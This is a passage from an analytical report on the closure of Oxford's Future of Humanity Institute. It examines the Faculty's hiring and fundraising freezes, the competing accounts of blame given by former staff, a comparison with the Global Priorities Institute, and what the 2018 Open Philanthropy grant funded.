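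Oxford's rules on carrying over donations and changing their purpose don't show what happened to any unspent money either. The university could have returned it, agreed a new use for it with Open Philanthropy, or kept it in the original account. Finding out which would require the university's ledger for the gift or its correspondence with Open Philanthropy.

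## How hiring slowed and then stopped

FHI had money left over because it could not hire people fast enough to spend it, and from 2020 it could hardly hire anyone. Ordinary university procedure caused most of the early delays, but the later stop was deliberate. Published accounts disagree about who made that decision and when.

### Hiring before the freeze

FHI's short contracts meant the Faculty had to hire often, and Sandberg partly blames the unspent money on the Faculty's limited capacity to hire. If FHI had 40 staff on two-year contracts, with end dates spread evenly, 20 contracts would end each year. At the 30% extension rate that Sandberg recalls, FHI would extend six of them and need 14 new people a year to stay the same size. On three-year contracts, it would need about nine.

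Bostrom complained to Ough that the Faculty thought of hiring as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later. At that rate, the Faculty's 60 or so permanent posts would produce one or two vacancies a year. His description is a caricature, and the Faculty also made fixed-term appointments, but replacing FHI's staff clearly gave it a lot of extra work.

The people judging candidates often worked in a different field. Sandberg says that in FHI's early years, research hires had to produce work that made sense to the Faculty members on the appointment panels. Outsiders could still be hired, as Sandberg was after explaining neuroscience to the panel at his 2005 interview. But he calls it "nearly impossible" to hire a senior person whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background,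 and that this sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups.

These obstacles affected the people FHI most needed, since senior specialists in machine learning or biotechnology rarely come from philosophy departments. FHI did sometimes hire from other disciplines, as when Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to start GovAI.

Donors could not solve the problem by funding higher salaries, because new staff's salaries had to fit Oxford's pay structure. In Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), Bostrom describes a Yale law graduate who started at FHI as an unpaid intern and became a low-level administrator. Bostrom says the job paid "next to nothing, because of university salary rules".

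This was evidently Carrick Flynn, who also handled the 308 emails about one small grant. He confirmed the number in an online discussion of Sandberg's report. At five minutes each, the emails would have taken more than three working days.

A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI also once lost a candidate because of slow procedures, though Ough gives no details of the post.

Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a COVID-19 forecasting project during the first wave of the pandemic and wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit planned to use it to hire external software engineers. The expansion never happened. FHI therefore had trouble accepting money as well as spending it, quite possibly before the freeze that Ough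 dates to late 2020.

FHI's staff had foreseen some of this. In 2019 they listed threats to the institute's survival in a shared document and voted on them. One participant told Ough that many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Bostrom later said he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when the rules and procedures were multiplying.

### What the freeze covered

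According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closure statement, the Faculty imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Sandberg's report contains the same sentence, so the two are effectively one account. Ough writes that the university froze hiring in late 2020, and that FHI could take on no new staff or research scholars. He describes the hiring and fundraising freezes as two of several restrictions, but doesn't list the others.

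The freeze had exceptions. Ough reports that it occasionally eased for a short time after negotiation, and Sandberg refers to "hiring freezes" in the plural. Neither says how many exceptions FHI got or for which posts. Some contracts could probably still be renewed, because otherwise the Faculty would not have needed a separate decision in late 2023 to stop renewing them.

Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant through the university for early-career programmes looks like an exception to the fundraising freeze, but FHI still needed separate permission to hire. It could have used such a grant to support DPhil students without employing them, but research scholars needed contracts.

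The hiring freeze also cut FHI off from the uncommitted part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant.

It is harder to tell who imposed the freeze. The Faculty may have made the decision and the university's administrators enforced it, but neither has published the decision. FHI tried to get someone higher up to overrule the Faculty and to find another department that would take the institute in. Either might have helped if the Faculty was responsible, so these attempts suggest that FHI's leaders saw the Faculty as the main obstacle.

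### Oxford's pandemic hiring restrictions

Oxford began a university-wide recruitment freeze on 21 April 2020, which was to last an initial 12 months. The vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, announced it in an email to staff as a response to the financial uncertainty of the pandemic, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020).

The University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) required departments to suspend recruitment to internally funded posts unless they had already made an offer or could meet strict conditions. It did not apply to posts in grades 1 to 10 that were fully funded by external grants. *Staff furloughed, top officials keep high salaries*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, mentions the same exemption for research posts.

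Most FHI researchers were probably in those grades, but the university had announced the 2018 money as a donation, and it is unclear from the protocol whether a donation counts as an external grant. The protocol's rules for associate professors and some researchers treat fully endowed posts as externally funded, which suggests but doesn't prove that a post paid for by a gift would count too.

The protocol's exemption may have been weaker for FHI's administrative posts. The general exemption covers externally funded posts of every kind, but the summary table requires the division or a central panel to approve externally funded support posts. If departments followed the table, FHI could have had trouble hiring the people who handled its other appointments.

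In November 2020 the university handed control of the restrictions to its academic divisions. This fits Ough's date for the FHI freeze, so the humanities division might have used its new discretion to stop FHI from hiring, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The only divisional rules available, the *Recruitment Protocol in MPLS*, are for the mathematical, physical and life sciences. They did not apply to research and support posts with at least 80% external funding. Another version, from June 2021, shows that that division still had recruitment controls then.

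The university-wide freeze is therefore a poor explanation for FHI's own freeze. It restricted recruitment but not fundraising, and it exempted many posts like those at FHI. In May 2020, a month after the university-wide freeze began, Open Philanthropy also gave FHI money to hire future research scholars, so it presumably expected those appointments to be possible. The pandemic rules may have slowed the hiring of administrators and might explain why one account dates the trouble to 2020 and the other to late 2020, but neither Sandberg nor Ough mentions them.

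### How the freeze shrank FHI

Suppose FHI had 40 staff when hiring stopped, their contracts ended at a steady rate, each extension lasted as long as the original contract, and nobody resigned. The table compares Sandberg's 30% extension rate with a 60% rate, in case FHI tried harder to keep people once it could not replace them.

| Contract length and share extended | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years | After 3 years |
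|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, 30% | 26 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
| Three years, 30% | 31 | 26 | 21 | 12 |
| Two years, 60% | 32 | 28 | 24 | 19 |
| Three years, 60% | 35 | 32 | 29 | 24 |

In the first row, for example, 30 of the 40 contracts end within 18 months. FHI extends nine of those 30, and the other ten contracts are still running, which leaves 19 people. The Research Scholars Programme was especially vulnerable because its posts lasted two years, after which it would be empty without new scholars or extensions.

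Headcount fell at about this rate. Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, left in June 2022, roughly 18 months after the date Ough gives for the freeze. By then, headcount was back to what it had been when she arrived in 2017. Ough doesn't give the number, but FHI's costs in 2017 were about £1 million, enough for 13 to 20 people at £50,000 to £75,000 each. FHI was expanding that year, so the true figure may have been higher.

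A fall from 40 to about 20 is close to the first row of the table, so expiring contracts alone could explain it. But some people left for other reasons. GovAI, by then FHI's largest team, left Oxford in 2021. If ten people left with it, and the other 30 had three-year contracts with a 30% extension rate, FHI would also have had about 20 staff after 18 months. The reported headcount fits both explanations, and the occasional easing of the hiring freeze makes them harder to tell apart.

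Losing administrators made the remaining work harder and left FHI with fewer people to arrange appointments, even when the Faculty allowed them. Flynn said it was no exaggeration that Singh sometimes worked 21 or 22 hours a day. When Singh left, the Faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. In 2022, FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

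FHI's supporters had looked for help outside the university long before the freeze. In a grant proposal on Open Philanthropy's website, a charity called the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI, 2017) asked for $403,890 to support its core team and hire staff to work with an AI research centre. BERI also expected to help FHI. It offered university researchers "rapid, flexible assistance" and was already hiring contractors and part-time employees to provide it. Open Philanthropy therefore had reason to know, before it made the large FHI grant, that university researchers could need outside help with practical tasks.

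The Charity Commission registered FHI's own charity, the Future of Humanity Foundation, on 23 November 2020, around the time Ough says hiring stopped. The charity may have been a response to this, but its founders may have started planning it earlier. In the year to March 2022 it had an income of £270,351 and spent £72,821, according to the Commission. That spending would pay for only about one member of staff, so the charity did not replace FHI's university posts.

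Open Philanthropy also funded FHI's administration and shared office through Effective Ventures, but that money could not replace those posts either. As an outside charity, Effective Ventures could not give researchers university posts, and it had no control over the money already in Oxford's accounts.

GovAI solved the problem most completely, by leaving the university. Sandberg says it did so to escape restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration. As an independent organisation, it could hire under its own rules. Its departure did not help the rest of FHI, though, and would not by itself have transferred any of the 2018 money that Oxford held for GovAI posts.

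FHI also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case to the vice-chancellor for giving the institute more autonomy. FHI staff told Ough that this "did not go down well with Oxford". He doesn't say when Open Philanthropy made the approach or whether it offered anything in return.

FHI's senior staff discussed several larger changes. One was to appoint a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom continued to direct its research. This might have improved the institute's management and its dealings with the Faculty, but the Faculty would still have controlled FHI's appointments.

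Joining one of Oxford's colleges could have changed that, because the colleges are separate from the university's departments and the 2020 recruitment freeze did not apply to them. The staff also considered leaving Oxford altogether, as GovAI had, but were reluctant to give up their connection with the university.

Talks about moving FHI to the Faculty of Physics got far enough to involve Physics itself. Physics belongs to the science division whose rules exempted posts with at least 80% external funding, so FHI might have found hiring much easier there. The move fell through, and Ough reports that FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it.

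Saving the institute became harder in January 2023, when a racist email Bostrom had written in 1996 became public. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any FHI work. His staff asked the university about the institute's future, but it would discuss the matter only with the director. Bostrom returned to his duties in August, after the university concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

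By then, an alternative outside Oxford was also being set up. Commenters on Sandberg's report noted that a company, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, had registered in August 2023, with a director who had worked at FHI or its sister institute. Bostrom later listed himself on his website as the company's principal researcher.

### The closure

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of FHI's remaining staff. Until then, FHI had a chance of keeping some people when their contracts ended. With no renewals and almost no new appointments, it would have disappeared within a few years even if the university had done nothing more.

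Bostrom had expected a slow end of this kind, and told Ough that he thought the Faculty would "let us bleed out", but the university closed FHI sooner, on 16 April 2024. In March, a university IT worker had told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with its decision to close FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him. If his account is right, the university closed FHI because it was short of administrative capacity, which is much the same reason Sandberg gives for FHI's slow hiring before the freeze.

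## Who was responsible for the breakdown

FHI publicly blamed the Faculty for the freeze, and the university has not publicly contradicted it. But people who worked at FHI disagree about whether the Faculty acted out of hostility and how much FHI itself was responsible for the breakdown. Almost all the evidence, including most of the criticism of FHI, comes from FHI's side. Nobody who took part in the decision has explained it in public, and Chris Timpson, who became the Faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough.

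### The case against the Faculty

Bostrom has called FHI's fate "death by bureaucracy". Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that he also spoke of a "pressure to conform". Sandberg describes the last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Carrick Flynn, who spent three and a half years at FHI, wrote in the online discussion of Sandberg's report that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." He also wrote that FHI's administrators kept it alive, but that doing so did terrible harm to their health, their family lives and sometimes their careers.

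Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the freeze and the measures around it were meant to stifle the institute's work, though a slow and indifferent bureaucracy could also explain what happened. Bostrom told him that the new rules of 2019 and 2020 were there "to throw sand into the gears". Several staff said that relations got worse after Timpson arrived.

The best evidence for hostility is the freeze on fundraising. A department short of administrators has a reason to limit hiring, but universities don't usually turn away money. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at another university, called the fundraising freeze extremely unusual and inferred "extraordinary institutional hostility".

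The Faculty may have had a more innocent reason for freezing FHI's fundraising. FHI already had money it could not spend, and most of what it raised was for staff. Any new gift would have meant either more appointments for the Faculty to process or a larger unspent balance for it to explain to a donor. Nobody has shown that the Faculty reasoned this way, but because it could have, the freeze doesn't prove hostility.

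There is little direct evidence about motives. An academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, and one former FHI researcher wondered whether they were jealous. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that later shared a building with FHI, blamed a personal grudge. None of the three claimed to have seen the decision being made.

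Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, offered a less dramatic explanation. He told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". If so, the Faculty was doing a lot of extra paperwork for research that earned it little of what it valued, which is enough to explain why it would be unhelpful even if nobody wanted to destroy FHI.

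The timing also weakens the staff's complaint about the new chair. Timpson arrived in the same year as the large grant, the Research Scholars Programme and the DPhil scholarships. FHI's demands on the Faculty were about to increase sharply whoever was in charge, so it is hard to separate the effect of a new chair from the effect of more work.

### The case against FHI's management

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked as an administrator at FHI for four years from 2011 and became the first executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he predicted that Bostrom's "garden variety incompetence" in managing the relationship with Oxford would turn out to be the biggest single cause of FHI's end. He later said he had borrowed the phrase from a commenter's list of Oxford's possible faults and would normally have put it more gently, but he stood by the claim.

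He supported it with a story from 2011. FHI's staff then regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting him once a month to talk through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, but some required a procedure that FHI had been ignoring, which had caused the administrator a lot of extra work. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime for FHI, even on Easter Monday, to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

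This is better evidence than most of the testimony because it describes a specific problem and a fix that worked. But it dates from 2011, when FHI was tiny, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that by the later years both sides were probably too frustrated for monthly meetings to be enough.

FHI kept causing small irritations. According to Ough, the university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly charges. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that Bostrom was stubborn about matters as small as fonts and expensive cups, and treated many dealings with the Faculty as battles to win.

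The argument is that FHI used up goodwill on trivial matters and then had none left for important ones. Something as minor as a SIM card would not have caused the hiring freeze by itself. Bostrom was also badly placed to rebuild that goodwill. He worked from the afternoon into the small hours and, by all accounts, spent little time on relations with the Faculty. Even Tanya Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years.

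Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar criticism while FHI still existed, in a letter he wrote to Bostrom when he resigned in August 2021. He shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies, and later with Ough, who describes it as gentle in tone but serious in substance. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that he delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

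Cotton-Barratt's letter is more persuasive than most recollections people offered after the closure, because he ran one of the main programmes the grant paid for and was writing to the person he was criticising while FHI might still have recovered. He told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would help FHI become "the best version of itself", and that he thought Bostrom had done a great job of building the institute.

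The letter eventually reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". He blamed a habit of extreme openness among effective altruists. The letter may have helped to prolong the freeze, but it can't have caused it, because the freeze began in 2020. If Bostrom is right about the lost year, FHI had been making some progress with the Faculty in mid-2021.

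Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, is harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that things were going wrong. She thinks stubbornness is good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that has to survive in a political environment. Cremer also thinks much of FHI's research was poor, so she is not a neutral witness, but her point about leadership doesn't depend on that opinion.

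Sandberg's testimony is the most damaging because he also wrote the line about suffocation. He concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the Faculty. He says FHI also made serious missteps several times in its messages to other parts of the university, because it misjudged how people would take them. He thinks FHI partly failed to replace its informal structure as it grew, and mentions a lack of delegation as one of the dangers. He and Cotton-Barratt largely agree about delegation and FHI's neglect of the university.

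Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, defended Bostrom. He argued that FHI had kept its independence for longer than comparable institutes, probably in large part because Bostrom refused to compromise. On this view, a director who tried harder to please the Faculty might have ended up with a more ordinary institute.

Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Bostrom's stubbornness had protected FHI's research but denied that it had to extend to paperwork. Following the travel rules would not have changed what anybody at FHI wrote about AI, and an institute with strange ideas has more reason to be easy to deal with in other ways. This seems right for disputes like those over Gmail and SIM cards, but less clearly so for hiring, where the Faculty's preference for conventional academics could affect the research itself. After speaking privately with other people from FHI, Habryka became more sympathetic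 to the worry that the story was becoming too one-sided.

Flynn still divided the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh, but he urged people to take his former colleague's view seriously. He also said that Ó hÉigeartaigh's difficult work on FHI's relations with the Faculty had helped keep the institute going.

### The strain of growth

Another explanation depends less on anyone's character. Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, passed on a second-hand account that FHI had grown too fast for a small department to cope with. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, objected that this was only a small part of the explanation.

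FHI's constant need for replacement staff supports Pace's version, and so does the timing of the freeze, which began soon after FHI reached its largest size.

The money also reduced FHI's need for the Faculty's approval. Sandberg writes that in the early years researchers felt strongly constrained to produce papers that other academics would recognise. He describes the later funding from Open Philanthropy as "generous and unrestricted", and says it freed FHI to expand however seemed most useful. Ough likewise thinks the mismatch with the Faculty increased as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations. So the grant helped to make FHI more work for the Faculty, and also weakened FHI's incentive to produce the kind of research the Faculty valued.

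Growth can't be the whole explanation, though. The quarrels Ó hÉigeartaigh described were already going on in 2011, when FHI had only a handful of researchers. If size had been the main problem, relations should have improved as FHI shrank, but the Faculty did not lift the freeze after GovAI left and headcount fell back to its 2017 level. A smaller FHI may still have been a burden because it was also losing its own administrators, which pushed more of the remaining work onto the Faculty, but by then the freeze itself was causing part of the problem.

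On this account, Open Philanthropy also bears some responsibility, since it paid for the growth. The doubts it published in 2017 did not concern FHI's host, but Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had good sources on the subject. Sandberg's references show that he had co-written the 2014 FHI report on technological risk with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt, among others. All three later described the trouble with the Faculty, or Bostrom's part in it, from experience. Beckstead may have asked them and judged the risk acceptable, but the public record doesn't show whether he did.

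### The university's position

The university defended itself publicly in a three-sentence statement, which it also sent to Ough. It said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. The statement covers only the closure, so the university has never given a public reason for the freeze.

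Bostrom says the university gave a lack of "operational bandwidth" as its reason. This is believable as far as it goes, but a shortage of capacity depends partly on how the university chooses to use its capacity. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab, which the Faculty of Philosophy would house. Oxford promised a community for "big-picture thinking" about AI, and Ough assumes that the university meant the lab to replace FHI.

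The announcement shows that the Faculty had room for another AI institute. The stated reason could still be true, because a new lab may need far less administration than an established institute with years of complicated contracts and gifts.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has defended Oxford more persuasively than the university itself has. He thinks its bureaucracy is bad and that the university behaved very badly at times, but not much worse than one should expect from such an old and enormous institution. Bostrom knew what Oxford was like, chose to be there and benefited from its reputation, especially at the beginning. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks this obliged Bostrom either to learn to work within the university's constraints or to take FHI elsewhere.

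### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how to do the most good, is the closest thing to a control case for FHI. It belonged to the same Faculty, took money from the same funder and also employed people close to effective altruism, including William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. It opened in 2018, the year of FHI's large grant.

GPI could still hire and raise money while FHI could not. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, GPI's second director, Eva Vivalt, credited its founding director, Hilary Greaves, with building a community of philosophers and economics researchers over its first few years. Vivalt later wrote in an online discussion that GPI had made a few hires in AI and in psychology. She arrived after those first few years, so the hires were almost certainly made during FHI's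 freeze. Good Ventures Foundation paid Oxford about $2.4 million for GPI in the year to June 2023.

The hiring freeze was therefore specific to FHI. The Faculty had no general ban on hiring for institutes of this kind, and the university was still taking this funder's money. Hostility to effective altruism as such is also a poor explanation for the freeze.

It is harder to say what FHI did differently, because it and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) differed in several ways at once. GPI set out to interest other academics in its questions. *History of GPI* lists papers in leading journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, and 20 academic workshops. These were the "currency" that Bowerman thought the Faculty valued. GPI's training programme in economics sent people on to Stanford, MIT and other universities, so even its junior staff had careers that a traditional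 academic would recognise.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also found a way to hire outside philosophy. An undated GPI job advertisement, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, is for a post in the Faculty of Philosophy, offered in partnership with the Department of Economics. Sandberg had found it "nearly impossible" to make senior appointments from other disciplines. The GPI post was for an experienced postdoctoral researcher, so it may have been less senior than the ones he had in mind, but it shows that the Faculty could employ economists when another department was involved. The contract was for four years, so it would come up for renewal half as often as the two-year contracts of FHI's scholars.

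Some of the Global Priorities Institute's posts were less convenient for the Faculty. Its *Pre-doctoral Research Fellow in Economics* (2020) offered a contract of one or two years, also in the Faculty of Philosophy. So the Faculty was willing to handle some short research contracts around the time it stopped FHI's hiring, though the advertisement may predate the freeze.

The comparison is good evidence that the Faculty singled FHI out, but it can't show why. GPI had no history of quarrels with the Faculty, and it may have asked for fewer appointments. The Faculty would have treated GPI better whether it resented FHI or was tired of dealing with problems FHI had caused.

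Ough cites the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as an institute that survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. GPI gives no reason for the closure. Vivalt had already resigned for personal reasons. She had also said that funding had become harder to get, though she denied that money was why GPI had cut back one of its fellowships. This isn't enough evidence to blame the closure on either the funder or the Faculty. GPI lasted only seven years, compared with almost 19 for FHI, so its example doesn't prove that a more conventional institute would have been safe at Oxford in the long run.

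### The 1996 email

Bostrom's racist email, which many people connect with FHI's end, became public in January 2023, more than two years after the freeze began. It could have caused the freeze only if the Faculty had known about it in 2020, and there is no evidence of that. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in autumn 2022, which embarrassed effective altruists generally, also came too late to have caused the freeze.

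Bostrom was 23 when he sent the email to a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to radically improve human biology. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how others would hear the claim. He says he apologised within 24 hours. In 2023 he learned that Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, was about to publish the email, so he published it himself with a new apology. In it, he said he completely repudiated the email. Some FHI staff disliked the apology too, and one former member called it "insensitive", according to Ough.

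Bostrom says the university told him the email had played no part in the closure. That is plausible, because FHI's future was already in doubt. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he contributed to a review of FHI's position and options within Oxford before the email came out, and he describes relations as highly dysfunctional by then. Still, the email may have made the closure more likely, because it damaged FHI's reputation and left the institute without a director who could negotiate for about seven months. The university cleared Bostrom of racism in August 2023, a few months before the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, so there was very little time to repair the damage.

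### Where the evidence points, and what would settle it

At FHI's farewell gathering, Toby Ord, one of its senior researchers, said its closure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. That fits the evidence better than any single explanation. The Faculty is probably responsible for the freeze, which went well beyond ordinary slowness and did not apply to GPI. FHI's leaders, especially Bostrom, bear much of the responsibility for the bad relations that came before it. Rapid growth made those bad relations much more damaging. The claim that the Faculty meant to destroy FHI remains unproven.

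Documents from the university could change this assessment considerably. These would be the most useful, if they survive:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Faculty board minutes from 2019 to 2021 | Who proposed the freeze, when it began and what reasons they gave |
| Correspondence about the freeze between the Faculty, the humanities division and FHI | Whether FHI received warnings, and whether it could have met conditions for lifting the freeze |
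| Hiring requests from FHI and GPI since 2018 | How many each institute made, how long they took and how many the Faculty refused |
| The review of FHI's position before January 2023 | Whether Oxford was already considering closure before the email came out |
| Open Philanthropy's approach to the vice-chancellor, and any reply | What the funder asked for and why it annoyed Oxford |
| The papers behind the closure decision | Whether "operational bandwidth" was the main reason |

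The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers Oxford, so anyone can ask for these records, though the university could withhold personal information and some internal discussions.

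## What the programmes and research teams delivered

The freeze stopped most of FHI's hiring a little over two years after the grant, and most of the results date from those two years or soon after. The evidence comes largely from FHI's own staff, who published far more about the Research Scholars Programme than about anything else the grant paid for.

### The Research Scholars Programme

The first nine scholars started in October 2018. FHI had picked them from about 150 applicants, according to *What FHI’s Research Scholars Programme is like* (rosehadshar, 2020), a forum post by the programme's project manager. FHI then took ten more from about 250 applicants, so by August 2020 it had appointed 19 people out of roughly 400, or just under 5%. A few others had turned down offers.

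By then, FHI was advertising for about eight more scholars to start in spring 2021. The project manager called them the third cohort, but FHI called them the "second" in its own notice. Applications closed in September 2020, shortly before the date Ough gives for the freeze. FHI may still have admitted some of the eight, but neither Ough nor Sandberg gives a number.

Nineteen posts is not many for a grant of this size. At up to £48,000 a year each, including the employer's contributions, they would have cost about £1.8 million over two years, roughly a fifth of what Open Philanthropy committed.

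FHI was close to effective altruism, but two consistent accounts, both given from memory, suggest that the selection was fairly open and that the posts didn't simply go to friends. Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme, recalled that just under half of the recruits were unknown to anyone on the selection committee before they applied, and that about half of the others had spoken to him only once. Max Daniel, a member of the first cohort, had worked at an effective altruist organisation for two years, yet he didn't know any of the other eight well and had never heard of four of them.

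Scholars could work on almost anything. One was investigating whether a few opportunities account for most of the good that people can do, and another was studying atomically precise manufacturing, or building things atom by atom. FHI tried to structure their work with six-week project cycles, quarterly reviews, an advisory board and a major project in the second year.

Some scholars advised the Czech and UK governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its national AI strategy, according to rosehadshar. Others helped run summer schools or mentored students on FHI's six-week Summer Research Fellowship, which took 11 of about 90 applicants in 2019 and 27 of about 300 in 2020. The fellowship did not open for applications in 2021, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship*.

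About 11 of the 19 scholars answered the project manager's questions about the programme. Most praised the freedom, though it also caused most of the complaints. One called joining the best career decision they could have made at the time. A scholar with a mathematics degree was used to proofs that were clearly right or wrong, and to a supervisor who chose the theorem. At FHI the scholar had to choose between methods from any discipline and found it hard to tell whether the work was going well. Others missed having senior people in their own subject, and one said the programme had helped more with personal growth than with "career or altruistic impact".

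The project manager wrote the post to attract applicants and left out some of the questions, so the praise in it is weaker evidence than the complaints. Open Philanthropy had worried in 2017 that FHI's junior researchers got little supervision. Three years later FHI had added advisers and regular reviews, but several scholars still had too little expert guidance.

### Where the first scholars went

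In 2020 FHI announced that ten scholars were leaving and published the plans of eight. The other two preferred to keep theirs private. The first cohort had only nine members, so one of the ten may have come from the second. The table follows FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*.

| Scholar | Next step |
|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with a part-time master's degree at Georgetown |
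| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biosecurity team while completing an Oxford DPhil |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of an Oxford DPhil place in autonomous machines, with an affiliation to FHI |
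| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute with a $200,000 grant |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics |

Nearly all of them stayed in FHI's fields, which was the programme's purpose. Three of the eight took jobs at FHI, so the programme was a useful source of staff for the other teams. Those three jobs are weaker evidence of whether other employers valued the training, and they left the scholars exposed to the freeze within months. Acharya joined another organisation that Open Philanthropy had helped to launch.

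Cotton-Barratt hoped the scholars would do more than find respectable jobs. In August 2020, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, someone asked him to imagine that ten years later the programme had succeeded far beyond expectations. He replied that scholars would have started "a whole stream of major new projects" (Cotton-Barratt, 2020). Gooen was the only one of the eight whose published plan was to run an organisation. But the first scholars were only just leaving, and Cotton-Barratt was mainly aiming at benefits about 40 years away, with those about 15 years away as a secondary target, so nobody can yet test whether the programme will achieve them.

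He also said FHI staff were tracking the results by recording where scholars went, asking them what they would otherwise have done, and comparing them with people who had narrowly missed joining. That comparison would be better evidence than anything now in public, even with such small numbers. Cotton-Barratt said FHI had no plans to publish it because he wanted to protect the scholars' privacy, though he liked the idea of releasing summaries once there was more data.

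Later careers are harder to follow. Sandberg says that the junior researchers who left during the freeze "have gone on to great things", but he doesn't list them. Much less public information is available about the second cohort than about the first.

### The DPhil scholarships

Oxford promised full funding for up to eight DPhil students, and FHI awarded scholarships. Sandberg doesn't say how many students there were, but he writes that they came from nearly every division of the university, and he mentions law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology.

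Inferring at least five students from Sandberg's list of five subjects is risky, because the list may include affiliated FHI students whose money came from elsewhere. One affiliated student, Bajgar, had funding from DeepMind and a UK research council.

Open Philanthropy made a separate grant for new DPhil positions in February 2020. This is a mildly encouraging sign, because it suggests that FHI had found enough good candidates to want more. It can't have reflected the first students' results, since they had been due to start only a few months earlier. Students on the new money could have started in autumn 2020 at the earliest, so any who took four years would still have been writing a thesis when FHI closed. They would have kept their places, because their degrees belonged to other departments, but they would have lost their office and the research group around them.

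### GovAI

GovAI is the clearest success among the larger parts of the plan. It grew from a handful of people into FHI's largest team, so for about three years FHI attracted and kept talent in AI governance, as Open Philanthropy had wanted.

Some of the team's best-known work was published before the grant, so it doesn't count among the grant's results. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI, grew out of a 2017 workshop and appeared in February 2018. Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, also published before the grant, challenged several common beliefs about competition with the United States.

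Dafoe's research agenda for the field followed later in 2018. In 2020 the team proposed the windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits. The promise has a low expected cost for a company while such profits are unlikely, but would bind the company if it made them. Sandberg calls the proposal influential but does not name a company that adopted it.

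In 2021 Prunkl, Dafoe and others published a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* about conference rules that require AI researchers to describe the wider effects of the work they submit. One of the research scholars, presumably Prunkl, had told the project manager in 2020 about a project on the same subject. If it was Prunkl, the programme for early-career researchers contributed directly to GovAI's output. In another 2021 study, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe examined the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, for lessons about governing AI.

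Members of the team also spoke to politicians. Dafoe presented to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and he was one of eight FHI staff the UK parliament invited to give presentations.

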